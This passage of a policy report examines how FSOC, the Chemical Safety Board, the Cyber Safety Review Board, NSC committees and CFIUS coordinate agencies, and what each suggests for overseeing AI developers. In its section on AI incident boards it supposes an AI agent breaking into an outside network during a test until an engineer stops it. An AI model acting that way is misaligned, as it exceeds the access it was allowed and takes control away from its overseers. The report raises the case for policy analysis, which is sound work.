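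FSOC's staff responded that they write the recommendations with the member agencies, so each agency knows which ones apply to it, and that many risks have no natural deadline. FSOC did name the date for LIBOR, an interest rate that many contracts relied on and that was due to end in June 2023. The staff also said that agencies might already be working on what the report recommended. That is a fair response to the criticism that agencies ignore the advice, but it weakens the claim that the advice changes anything.

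The bank failures of 2023 are a harder case for FSOC. In its 2021 report, the council advised agencies to make sure financial institutions paid attention to the risk of rising interest rates. Its members and their staff committees discussed that risk at 12 meetings between June 2022 and January 2023, and the council made more recommendations about it in its 2022 report. Three banks failed in March and May 2023 as rates rose. In its early work on two of them, GAO blamed risky strategies and poor management of cash and risk.

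FSOC had identified the right danger well ahead of time. Its members included the agencies that supervised banks and had the power to order changes, but FSOC had no way to make them use that power on particular banks. GAO has asked Congress since 2016 to consider giving FSOC authority that matches its mission. In 2023 it also recommended that FSOC regularly review its own effectiveness, and the Treasury agreed only in part.

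### The 2026 audit

In March 2024, a council of the financial agencies' inspectors general set up a working group under the Treasury's inspector general to audit FSOC's designation process. The group interviewed FSOC's staff, sent a questionnaire to member agencies and reviewed how FSOC coordinated with the Federal Reserve. Its audit covers December 2019 to July 2024.

CIGFO published the results in July 2026 in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The auditors found that FSOC had documented its consultation with member agencies on the 2023 guidance, and that the agencies thought the process helped FSOC do its job. But the auditors declined to answer their first question, whether the guidance was good enough to deal with threats, because FSOC had since proposed to replace it.

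The auditors' one concern was that FSOC's committee for supporting designations had not met during the period, although its charter requires it to meet every quarter. FSOC explained that nobody had selected a company for designation and that two other committees were watching for threats. The auditors accepted this and suggested changing the charter so that the committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

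That is sensible, since quarterly meetings with nothing to discuss would waste everyone's time. It also shows how little an audit of process can reveal. The member agencies were in effect evaluating their own council, and there was no designation for the auditors to examine.

### Restraint or erosion?

Industry groups and many members of Congress think FSOC should be slow to designate companies. They argue that a wrong designation could burden one company with rules that its competitors escape, and that rules for banks may not suit an insurer or a fund manager. They also want stable guidance. During the House debate in February 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga complained that the "back-and-forth guidance" had kept businesses from planning ahead (Congressional Record, 2026). He also said that there had previously been no consultation with companies or their regulators, which is an overstatement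 because the act gave companies a hearing and the 2012 guidance had FSOC consult a company's main regulator.

Critics reply that the power is useless if FSOC can almost never use it. Three former Treasury secretaries and a former Federal Reserve chair, Ben Bernanke, warned that the changes made in Trump's first term would make it "impossible to prevent the build-up of risk" in such institutions. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other advocacy groups, makes a similar objection to the 2026 proposal. Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC's Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations* (2026) lists the companies that might escape designation, including insurers, nonbank mortgage lenders, and private credit firms.

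Much of this dispute is about whether regulating activities is a real alternative to designating companies. In principle, regulating activities is fairer and may reach more of the risk, because a dangerous practice can be spread over many firms. But FSOC can impose supervision on a company, whereas it can only recommend that another regulator act on an activity. Putting activities first therefore means trying the weaker power before the stronger one. The weaker power has produced little, and the Congressional Research Service found that agencies had adopted almost no activities-based rules on systemic risk since 2019. On that record the critics have the better argument, though they have yet to explain how a new designation would survive the kind of politics and litigation that ended the old ones.

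Congress may write part of the stricter approach into law. Unlike guidance, a statute would also bind the next administration's council. The FSOC Improvement Act would stop FSOC from voting on a proposed designation until it had consulted the company and its main regulator and found that other measures were impracticable or insufficient. FSOC could waive this in an emergency. Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, with Huizenga, a Republican, as co-lead. A House committee approved it by 47 votes to 4 in September 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FSOC Improvement Act* (2026), a letter supporting the bill. The House passed it by voice vote on February 9, 2026, and two days later it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Congress Docket's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025*, a page that tracks the bill, showed no further action as of mid-2026.

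### FSOC's own work on AI

FSOC noticed AI fairly early. In its December 2023 annual report, it identified the use of AI in financial services as a vulnerability for the first time and recommended monitoring it. In June 2024, FSOC held a conference on AI and financial stability with the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington.

The emphasis changed under the next Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In December 2025 he announced an AI working group to help member agencies use AI, find regulations that hinder its responsible use by financial firms, and assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability. Its list of risks includes a mismatch between how much companies invest in AI and how much it is used, effects on jobs, and dependence on particular sources of credit, energy and supplies.

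Bessent told the meeting that a "short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" could keep the financial sector from using AI fully, and he encouraged agencies to remove rules that discouraged experiments with it. He also said appropriate risk management was important, but two of the working group's three aims are about using more AI, and the third is mainly about its dangers.

U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) reports that FSOC and the Treasury had held four roundtables with industry by July 2026. The roundtables covered cybersecurity, financial stability, and how firms govern and profit from AI. At the July meeting, members heard presentations on the roundtables and the working group. The Treasury reported no vote on AI and no recommendation to any regulator. So far this work has reached the first two steps of the test, but it would be fair to give the working group more time before concluding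 that it will stop there.

### Could FSOC's model work for AI developers?

FSOC cannot designate an AI developer, even one whose models endanger banks. Its power covers nonbank financial companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act counts a company as one only if at least 85% of its revenue or assets come from financial activities. Selling models to banks does not make a developer a financial company.

FSOC could reach developers indirectly. It could recommend that bank regulators set standards for the AI that banks buy, and banks would then pass those standards on in their contracts. Its mission also extends to threats from outside the financial industry, so it could ask Congress for a law. But Congress has not acted on any of FSOC's recommendations for legislation so far.

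Designating developers would therefore take a new statute, and it would have to do more than replace "financial company" with "AI company". It would have to define which harms count, because FSOC's test is a threat to financial stability, which might cover a model that can break into payment systems but not one that helps someone make a biological weapon. It would also need a supervisor for designated companies. FSOC had the Federal Reserve, which has examiners and legal powers over banks. The nearest equivalent for AI is CAISI, which has no such powers.

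The supervisor would then need standards to enforce. Capital requirements help a company absorb financial losses, but they do nothing to stop a model from finding flaws in software. Standards were the weakest part of the 2013 and 2014 designations, even though the Federal Reserve was adapting rules it knew well. An AI supervisor would have less to start from. If Congress wanted designation to have an effect, it would probably do better to have the standards drafted before the first company was designated.

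Speed is another problem. FSOC took more than a year after finishing its rule to designate its first companies, and a frontier model could be out of date before a process like that ended. Designating the developer instead of each model would help, as would an automatic threshold like the one Congress uses for large banks, which come under stricter rules without a vote. An automatic rule leaves fewer chances for delay or lobbying, but someone has to choose what to measure. The computing power used to train a model is easy to count but may be a poor guide to what the model can do. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant, though their results are easier to dispute.

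Congress would also have to decide whether an AI council must estimate the likelihood of harm before designating a developer, an issue on which FSOC lost the MetLife case. If the council had to estimate the likelihood of a harm that has never happened, developers could challenge almost any figure it chose. The statute could avoid this by basing designation on what a model can do and having the supervisor weigh costs when it writes the standards. Giving companies a way to shed the designation seems worth copying, since GE Capital's example shows that a company may change a good deal to escape it. The bargain offered to the clearing systems also seems worth copying, because developers might resist designation less if it brought them something useful, such as classified warnings about attempts to steal their models.

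None of FSOC's ten voting members runs an agency that tests frontier models or defends networks against them, so an AI council would need different members. It would also need a different voting rule, because under FSOC's rule a chair who opposed designation on principle could block every case while in office.

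## What can a chemical safety board achieve without the power to regulate?

The CSB is an investigative body with five seats for individual experts, not a council of agencies. People still propose it as a model for AI because it publicly explains accidents even when a weak rule or a missed inspection was part of the cause, which regulators find awkward to do themselves.

Congress created the board in 1990 and modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane and train crashes. Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* attributes the board's creation to growing frustration with how existing agencies investigated major chemical accidents. The board began work in 1998.

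### From accident to recommendation

Companies must tell the board about any accidental chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage. In 1990 Congress ordered the board to write this rule, but the board did so only in 2020, after losing a lawsuit over the delay. In fiscal 2025 companies reported 120 incidents and the board opened six investigations, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). The board says limited resources kept it from investigating more, and it now publishes short summaries of incidents its staff could not visit. The first three volumes of summaries covered 81 incidents, with 14 deaths and more than $3.5 billion in property damage.

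For a small body, the board has strong powers to gather information. Investigators can enter the site, inspect records and equipment, and take samples. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a court can enforce the subpoena. In return, the law bars anyone from using the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Companies still have much to fear from a public report, but this rule gives them one less reason to dispute its wording.

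The CSB's investigators then look for the cause, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, mainly asks whether an employer broke a rule. The CSB also asks about things no rule may cover, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance. After a toxic release killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the board blamed deferred maintenance, poor planning and poor communication between operators. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) describes the board's findings on a June 2025 explosion at a Shell plastics plant in Pennsylvania, where someone had opened valves by mistake and let flammable gas flow back into a furnace. Shell put the damage at $95 million, more than six times the board's annual budget.

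The board members vote on the final report and its recommendations, which can go to anyone, including the company, a trade association, a union, a body that writes technical standards, or a local, state or federal agency. Most recipients are free to ignore them, but the law requires the EPA and the Labor Department to answer in writing within 180 days, saying either that they will comply or why they won't.

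Staff follow up on each recommendation, and the board members vote again to change its status. A vote to close it can mean that the recipient did what the board asked, did more, or found an acceptable alternative. It can also mean that the recipient refused, that the board changed its mind, or that the recommendation no longer applied, for example because the plant shut down.

### What the numbers measure

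In September 2025 the board had 42 staff, a budget of $14.4 million and only two of its five seats filled. It had issued 1,025 recommendations since 1998 and closed 902 (88%) of them.

That figure includes every kind of closure, so it isn't an adoption rate. If, for example, one closure in five was for something other than acceptable action, recipients would have adopted about 722 recommendations, or 70% of the total. The real share could be higher or lower. As in the earlier 40-recommendation example, the figure also includes recipients that would have acted anyway. After a fatal explosion, insurers, prosecutors and workers already press a company to fix its plant. The board's advice to trade associations, standards bodies and regulators is a better measure of its influence, because it can change plants that have not yet had an accident.

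The board has also been much slower than it is now. Some of the investigations still open in July 2022 dated from 2016, and a single member ran the board for much of 2020 and 2021. New leadership cleared the backlog by December 2023 and, over three years, issued 22 reports with 161 recommendations. The four investigations the board finished in fiscal 2025 took between 365 and 465 days. The board calls itself one of the most efficient and productive agencies in the federal government. It has a reason to promote itself, since the White House wants to close it, but its reports are public and easy to count. It is much harder to establish whether they made accidents rarer.

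### Trailers and dust

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Those killed had been working in or near temporary office trailers close to a unit that operators were restarting. In October 2005, before issuing its final report, the board urged the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, to write guidance on keeping trailers away from dangerous units. The institute published that guidance in 2007 without a regulator having to act.

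Combustible dust, such as fine particles of sugar, wood, plastic or metal, can explode when it hangs in the air near a spark. After three dust explosions killed 14 workers in 2003, the board searched for past cases and found 281 fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, with 119 deaths. In November 2006 it recommended that OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, write a dust standard for general industry, as OSHA had already done for grain elevators. Fifteen months later, dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia and killed 14 more workers.

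OSHA answered the board, stepped up its dust inspections and in 2009 began work on a standard. In 2013 the board voted to label OSHA's progress unacceptable. In 2017 OSHA dropped the standard from its agenda, citing limited resources and other priorities. OSHA had met its duty to respond to the board, but that duty includes no deadline for issuing a rule and no penalty for abandoning one.

OSHA deserves some sympathy, because a dust standard would have covered a huge variety of workplaces, many of them small, and GAO once found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard. Moving a trailer is cheap by comparison. The CSB seems to do best when the recipient of a recommendation can act quickly at modest cost, and worst when the remedy is a new federal rule.

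### Six attempts to abolish it

The Trump administration argues that the CSB duplicates work by the EPA and OSHA. This is partly true, since all three may send people to the same accident. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, replied in Maui News that only the CSB looks for root causes beyond the existing regulations. The board can also criticize the regulators. In 2026 it warned that the administration's plan to loosen accident prevention rules would be "a significant step backwards", which the EPA probably wouldn't say publicly about its own plan.

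By January 2026, the Trump White House had asked Congress to eliminate the Chemical Safety Board in five budget requests, and Congress had refused each time, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The board's *Budget Request FY 2027* was the sixth such request and proposed $0 in funding.

| Fiscal year | White House request | House committee | Senate committee | Outcome |
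|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Eliminate the board | $8.2 million | $14.4 million | $14.0 million |
| 2027 | Eliminate the board | $14.0 million | Released its bill on November 12, 2026 | Undecided; stopgap funding to December 11, 2026 |

The 2026 money was part of a larger bill that passed the Senate 82–15 and the House 397–28. For 2027, House appropriators first proposed $8 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The bill that the committee approved in June 2026 had the full $14 million (Congressional Research Service, *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has since published its own version. Neither bill had become law by early December, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that lawmakers expected to pass another temporary extension.

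Surviving in this way has hampered the board, which lists uncertain funding among its main problems and says a federal hiring freeze kept it from filling critical jobs. Meanwhile, accidents continue. On May 26, 2026, a tank of caustic liquid failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and 11 workers died. By August the board's investigators had found that the tank had earlier been assessed as unfit for service, according to PBS News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). They were still investigating the cause.

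### A true interagency body: the 2013 working group

In April 2013 a fire at a fertilizer business in West, Texas, set off its stock of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The business had told Texas authorities about the ammonium nitrate but had not told the Department of Homeland Security, which regulated the security of such sites. The EPA's accident prevention rules covered the ammonia stored there but not the ammonium nitrate. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985.

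Councils exist to fix coordination failures like this one, and in August 2013 President Obama created a working group by executive order. Homeland Security, the EPA and the Labor Department led it together, with the Justice, Agriculture and Transportation departments as members. The order gave the group deadlines but no powers beyond those its members already had.

The group completed its easier tasks fairly quickly. The agencies issued joint advice on storing ammonium nitrate, compared their lists of facilities to find businesses that had failed to register, and ran a pilot project in New York and New Jersey. In mid-2014 the group sent the president a report with a long plan of action.

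Binding rules took longer and did not last. In January 2017, a week before Obama left office, the EPA published a rule that required many plants to investigate the root causes of accidents and hire outside auditors afterward. Under Trump, the EPA delayed the rule and in 2019 repealed most of it. The Biden administration restored much of it in 2024, and the second Trump administration has set out to loosen the restored rule. OSHA tried to extend its standard on hazardous processes to farm suppliers like the one in West by reinterpreting an exemption, but in 2016 a federal appeals court held that it had to go through full rulemaking.

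None of these rules put ammonium nitrate under the EPA's accident prevention program. In its 2016 report on West, the CSB had recommended that the EPA or OSHA regulate the chemical more strictly, but it had no more success than the working group.

The working group still reached the fourth step of the five-step test, because a member agency used its legal powers to issue a rule. The CSB did not get that far on dust. But the working group's main result depended on who was president, unlike the trailer guidance. The two bodies also needed each other more than their records suggest. The CSB could explain an accident but had no power to regulate. The working group's members had that power, but they were being asked to judge gaps in their own rules.

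### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest digital equivalent of these bodies is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in May 2021 and Homeland Security set up in February 2022. Its 15 original members served part-time. Roughly half were officials from agencies such as the NSA, the FBI and CISA, and the rest were cybersecurity specialists from companies and nonprofits. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

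The Cyber Safety Review Board had some freedom in choosing its cases. Biden ordered it to begin with the Russian operation that had spread through SolarWinds software, but it began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. Its second report dealt with Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers.

The third report had the most effect. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials for email accounts. They read the mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. The board's report, published in April 2024, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, cloud companies in general and the government.

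Microsoft cooperated with the review and, while it was under way, corrected its public account of how the hackers had probably obtained the key, after the board repeatedly asked about it. In June 2024 the company's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. So an advisory board with no legal power over Microsoft helped change the company's behavior, which is the fifth step of the test.

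Three circumstances helped the board. The US government is one of Microsoft's largest customers, the victims included a cabinet secretary and a member of Congress, and Congress was paying attention. A company that sold little to the government might have refused to answer the board's questions. The Department of Homeland Security saw this weakness and in 2023 asked Congress to give the board a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not grant it.

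The board's industry members knew how cloud systems work, and its government members could bring in classified information. But several members worked for Microsoft's competitors, including the deputy chair, a Google executive, who stepped aside for the Microsoft review. Critics told a Senate committee in January 2024 that the board needed full-time members and more independence from both industry and government, which would have made it more like the NTSB.

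The board lost its members before it could change. On January 20, 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. This stopped the board's review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telephone companies. Homeland Security could dismiss the members with a memo because the board was based on an executive order and the law gave its members no fixed terms.

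### Would an AI incident board do better?

In 2016, before today's AI models existed, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" for software, along the lines of the NTSB. An AI incident board would investigate serious failures, publish the causes and recommend changes, without regulating anyone.

| | CSB | 2013 working group | Cyber Safety Review Board |
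|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Statute | Executive order | Executive order |
| Members | Up to five full-time experts | Six departments and agencies | Officials and outside specialists, part-time |
| Own power to compel evidence | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to answer its recommendations | EPA and Labor Department | None | None |
| Clearest result | Industry guidance on trailers, 2007 | EPA rule, 2017, later mostly repealed | Security changes at Microsoft, 2024 |

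Such a board is attractive for AI because it can be useful before anyone agrees on rules. Developers, the firms that test their models and standards bodies could all act on a good account of a failure. Recommendations to regulators would immediately run into the same problem as those on dust, because no US agency has general authority to write rules for frontier models.

#### What counts as an accident

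The CSB has a fairly clear trigger: a chemical release that kills or seriously injures someone or causes serious property damage. Many AI failures worth studying would not meet a threshold like that. For example, an AI agent might break into an outside network during a test before an engineer stops it within minutes. Nobody is hurt and the damage is trivial, but other developers would badly want to know how it happened.

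If any dangerous or unexpected behavior triggered an investigation, though, the board would have more cases than it could handle. The CSB opens about one case for every 20 reports, even with a much narrower definition. A workable statute might require the board to investigate a few kinds of events, such as a death or the theft of a frontier model, and let it choose among the rest. Laws that oblige developers to report incidents could supply the candidates, but the board would still have to investigate beyond the company's report. It would also need to work faster than the CSB, since after 400 days the developer may have retired the model.

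#### Who preserves the evidence

Even physical evidence is hard to secure. After the explosion in West, the CSB's chairman complained to Congress that investigators from the federal explosives bureau had kept his team off the site for weeks and altered it with heavy equipment while looking for the source of the fire. *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) describes how workers at Longview have had to preserve evidence while dismantling the failed tank, with a state safety deadline approaching.

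In an AI case, the evidence would include the exact version of the model, the instructions it received, and logs of what it did with other software. Nearly all of this would be on the developer's or its customers' computers, and routine deletion would destroy some of it unless someone acted quickly. Microsoft had not kept the logs that might have shown how the hackers took its signing key, so subpoena power wouldn't have helped the Cyber Safety Review Board obtain them, and the board had to publish without a definite answer.

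So an AI board would need a rule that developers keep certain records for a set time, and the power to order them to preserve everything relevant within hours of an incident. The CSB's statute provides these only in part. The board would also need an agreement with the FBI about who gets access first when the incident might be a crime. AI evidence is better than a ruined tank in one respect, because investigators can copy a saved model and run it many times, although they may not be able to recreate the websites and people it was dealing with.

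#### Can the president fire the members?

Under the law that created the CSB, the president may remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same protection FTC members had. That protection is now in doubt because the Supreme Court struck down the FTC provision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld the provision. The majority held that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will.

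The decision does not settle the status of a board that only investigates. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the Supreme Court called each of these powers executive. It declined to define the outer limits of executive power and pointed to an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A board that could only study incidents and publish reports would have a decent argument that Congress may still protect its members from removal.

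The argument for protecting board members from dismissal gets weaker as the board gains power to compel information. The CSB's reporting rule binds companies, and its subpoenas force them to hand over documents. A court might treat both as executive power, and an AI board that could order a developer to preserve a model would face the same risk. Congress may therefore have to choose between an investigator with strong information powers and one whose members the president cannot dismiss. The information powers look like the better choice because AI developers control so much of the evidence.

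The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could also protect such a board with procedural rules, such as a quorum. The NTSB's statute requires one. A quorum would stop a president from removing all but one loyal member and letting that member decide alone. But the report also warns that such rules can leave an agency unable to act. A strict quorum of three would have stopped the CSB from voting in 2020 and again in late 2025, when it was still producing reports with two members.

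A statute would still protect a board from closure better than an executive order does, even if it could not protect the members from dismissal. Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board in a day. The White House has tried six times to close the Chemical Safety Board, but the board is still investigating because it exists in law and Congress controls its money.

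## How do national security committees settle disputes between agencies?

Agencies in a national security dispute can appeal to the president, who can order the losing side to comply. This affects how officials bargain even when the president never hears of the dispute, since anyone who holds out may have to defend the refusal to him. The Chemical Safety Board, by contrast, pressed for a dust standard for more than ten years and had nobody to appeal to when OSHA gave up on it.

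The National Security Council is the president's main forum for disputes between agencies. Its committees deal with general policy and have no fixed timetable. Two other arrangements decide individual cases under legal deadlines. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign deals for security risks, and a separate procedure lets several departments decide on export licenses together.

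### A disputed paper on its way up

Trump set out the NSC's current hierarchy of committees on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). These committees might, for example, have to settle a disagreement between agencies over whether the NSA or CAISI should test new frontier models for cyber abilities.

The dispute starts in a policy coordination committee, where assistant secretaries from the departments meet under a chair from the NSC staff, the permanent secretariat that prepares meetings and follows up on decisions. The staff write a paper with, say, three options: the NSA tests everything, CAISI tests everything and passes on the results, or the two divide the work by classification. The staff must report each agency's view accurately, but they can also add options that no agency proposed, which helps when every agency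 has proposed only the plan that favors it.

If the assistant secretaries can't agree, the paper goes to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials. The deputies can settle the matter or check that the paper is ready for the Principals Committee, where cabinet members meet under the national security adviser.

The principals have unusually explicit voting rules. They reach consensus when every voting member present either backs the same option or formally abstains, and staff record the votes. If they don't reach consensus and at least one of them formally objects, the question goes to the NSC, which the president chairs. The principals also vote separately on whether the issue needs the president's attention, and a single yes vote can send it to him.

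An objection in the Principals Committee therefore sends the decision to the president, whereas under negative coordination it stops the proposal. If the defense secretary refuses to accept the CAISI option, the president must choose and may overrule him. An official who expects to lose has a good reason to settle the dispute at a lower level.

After the meeting, the NSC's executive secretary circulates a record of what the principals decided, what they left open and what each agency has to do. A written record is useful because the losing side often remembers the argument differently. Anyone who thinks the record is wrong has three business days to object in writing, and can eventually appeal to the White House chief of staff.

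The escalation process has two weak points that matter for AI. The NSC's regular members include the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense, Energy and the Interior, but not the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI. The national security adviser also decides who attends each meeting, and only voting members who attend count toward consensus. An adviser who left Commerce out could therefore report that everyone agreed on the NSA. Most advisers would presumably invite Commerce to a discussion of its own unit, but as a guest rather than a regular member. Akin Gump's *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities* (2025), a law firm's analysis, expected the new rules to allow faster decisions, and they may well do so, partly because fewer people need to attend.

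The other weak point is that the memorandum sets no limit on how long a paper can stay at any level, though it gives officials three days to dispute the minutes.

### What moves a paper, and what goes wrong

A paper moves fastest when the chair is close to the president, because agencies then assume the chair knows what he wants. In mid-2026, according to Horizon, Marco Rubio was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, the first person to hold both jobs since Henry Kissinger in the 1970s. Few chairs could get an answer from the president more easily, but Rubio also ran a department with its own positions, so he might have to referee disputes involving it.

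Closeness to the president can also tempt the staff to take over the agencies' work. Robert Gates, defense secretary under Presidents Bush and Obama, complained in his memoir that White House staff called military commanders in the field. In 2016 Congress capped the NSC's professional staff at 200, largely in response to such complaints.

Committees can also fail by revising a paper until nobody objects to it. A Senate subcommittee under Henry Jackson criticized President Eisenhower's NSC for this around 1960. It said agencies bargained over the wording until general phrases hid their disagreements, which left the president with a recommendation that was hard to reject but impossible to use. The usual remedy is to present separate written options, because the supporters of each can state it as clearly as they want.

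The most damaging failures have come from decisions that skipped the committees. In March 2003 President Bush and his NSC approved a plan to keep most of the Iraqi army in place. In May the American administrator in Baghdad dissolved it, and Secretary of State Colin Powell later said that nobody had asked him. In AI policy, Trump said in August 2025 that he had negotiated with Nvidia's chief executive over letting the company sell AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Horizon also mentions reports that David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, intervened to delay an early version of the 2026 AI order. A president is free to decide this way, but the agencies may then receive a decision without having been asked what could go wrong, and without a record of what they should do next.

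In 2025 the administration cut the NSC staff sharply. In January it sent home about 160 career officials on loan from other agencies. In May, weeks after Rubio took over, it put more than 100 staff on leave. Press reports disagreed on how many people would remain, and the lowest estimates were around 50.

There is a reasonable case for a small NSC staff. Brent Scowcroft, whose NSC under the first President Bush is often held up as the model, managed with about 50 professionals, too few to take over the Pentagon's operations. But under Trump's rules, NSC staff chair every policy coordination committee, draft the options and follow up on assigned tasks. With so few people, they have to choose which disputes to take on, and AI disputes compete with wars for their time. The 2026 AI order gave the NSC no role, though that may be because other White House offices wanted the job more.

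### The AI memoranda of 2024 and 2026

President Biden used the NSC process to set AI policy for the national security agencies. His October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, made CAISI's predecessor the main government contact for developers willing to have their models tested. It assigned classified testing for cyber risks to the NSA and for nuclear risks to the Energy Department, and it created a coordination group of the agencies' chief AI officers.

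Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It sets 11 tasks, four due by September 3 and seven by October 3. They include updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, speeding up purchases of advanced models from several vendors, and writing a plan for secure computing facilities. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads can grant waivers for up to a year but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

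NSPM-11 is a much better coordination tool than most of FSOC's recommendations because it assigns nearly every task to a named official and sets a date. It is weaker on settling disagreements between those officials. For example, three officials must write a joint strategy on AI risk in coordination with three more, then submit it to another four for review. The memorandum names no one to break a tie among these ten offices and sets no consequence for missing a deadline. The national security adviser is one of the four reviewers, so he could still send a stalled strategy up through the NSC's committees.

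In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz differ on how much the new memorandum changed. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change because both Biden and Trump made human commanders responsible for how the military uses AI, but he questions whether this White House will follow the memorandum. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees a real shift in testing. Biden's approach relied on a civilian standards body and voluntary cooperation, while Trump's brings testing into the national security agencies and writes the requirements into contracts.

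In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, is harsher, accusing the memorandum's drafters of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Nguyen thinks Congress should decide the limits on military and intelligence uses of AI. He has identified a limit of the NSC's committees, which can settle a dispute between the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, but not one between the president and Congress, or between the Pentagon and a company that refuses its terms.

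### CFIUS: a committee with a deadline

CFIUS, created in 1975, has nine permanent members. Seven are departments: Treasury (the chair), State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The other two are the US Trade Representative and the White House science office.

A company that files a full notice of a deal starts a 45-day review. If CFIUS members need longer, they can investigate for up to 45 more days and, in extraordinary circumstances, another 15. If they send the case to the president, he must announce a decision within 15 days. The whole process takes at most 120 days. For simpler deals, companies can file a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, although the answer may be a request for a full notice.

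Most filings are voluntary, but filing is mandatory for some investments in US businesses that make critical technologies. It is also mandatory for some deals in which an investor partly owned by a foreign government takes a substantial stake in a business with such technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A company that fails to make a mandatory filing can face a penalty of $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

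CFIUS can also open a case on its own initiative, even after a deal has closed. But once CFIUS clears a deal, the government will not normally review it again. This promise, called a safe harbor, gives companies a strong reason to file even when they don't have to.

CFIUS can clear a deal on conditions. It may require the company to keep certain data or equipment in the United States, limit who can see a technology, appoint a government-approved security officer, or guarantee supplies to the government. The Treasury and at least one other member agency then monitor each agreement. In 2024 the government fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaking such an agreement, the committee's largest penalty at that time.

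The table gives the main figures that CFIUS reported for 2025.

| CFIUS in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Short declarations assessed | 140, of which 51 were mandatory |
| Full notices reviewed | 207 |
| Notices that went on to an investigation | 114 |
| Notices withdrawn | 61 (51 refiled, 10 with the deal abandoned) |
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement or order | 15 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 |
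| Agreements and conditions under monitoring at year's end | 234 |

Presidents seldom have to decide a case. From 2016 to 2025, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) received 2,263 notices of deals within its jurisdiction, and only nine led to a presidential decision. CFIUS has most of its effect earlier, when a company accepts conditions or abandons a deal because it expects to lose.

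CFIUS reviews can also last longer than the legal deadlines suggest. A company whose time is running out can ask to withdraw its notice and file it again, which starts a new 45-day period. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) calculates that almost a quarter of notices since 2022 have run past 90 days in this way. Companies often prefer refiling to a refusal, and it gives both sides time to negotiate conditions. Deadlines also pause when Congress fails to fund the government on time. For cases filed in 2025, these pauses totaled more than 120 days. Excluding those days, CFIUS cleared 67% of cases within the first 30 or 45 days.

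Follow-up seems to have declined in 2025. CFIUS reported 40 site visits to check compliance that year and no civil penalties. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* lists 79 visits and five penalties in 2024. Shutdowns and staff shortages may explain part of the drop.

CFIUS members could not agree on Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion bid for U.S. Steel. The committee's rules require it to send deadlocked cases to the president, which it did on December 23, 2024. Biden blocked the deal on January 3, 2025, within the 15 days he had to decide. Trump then ordered a new review and approved the deal in June with conditions, including a special share that gives the government a say in some of the company's decisions. The deadlock rule worked as intended, since the agencies' disagreement did not leave the companies waiting indefinitely, but forcing a decision by a deadline did not ensure a good one.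 Two presidents reached opposite results on much the same facts, in a case that involved a powerful union and a swing state.

### Export licenses: when silence counts as consent

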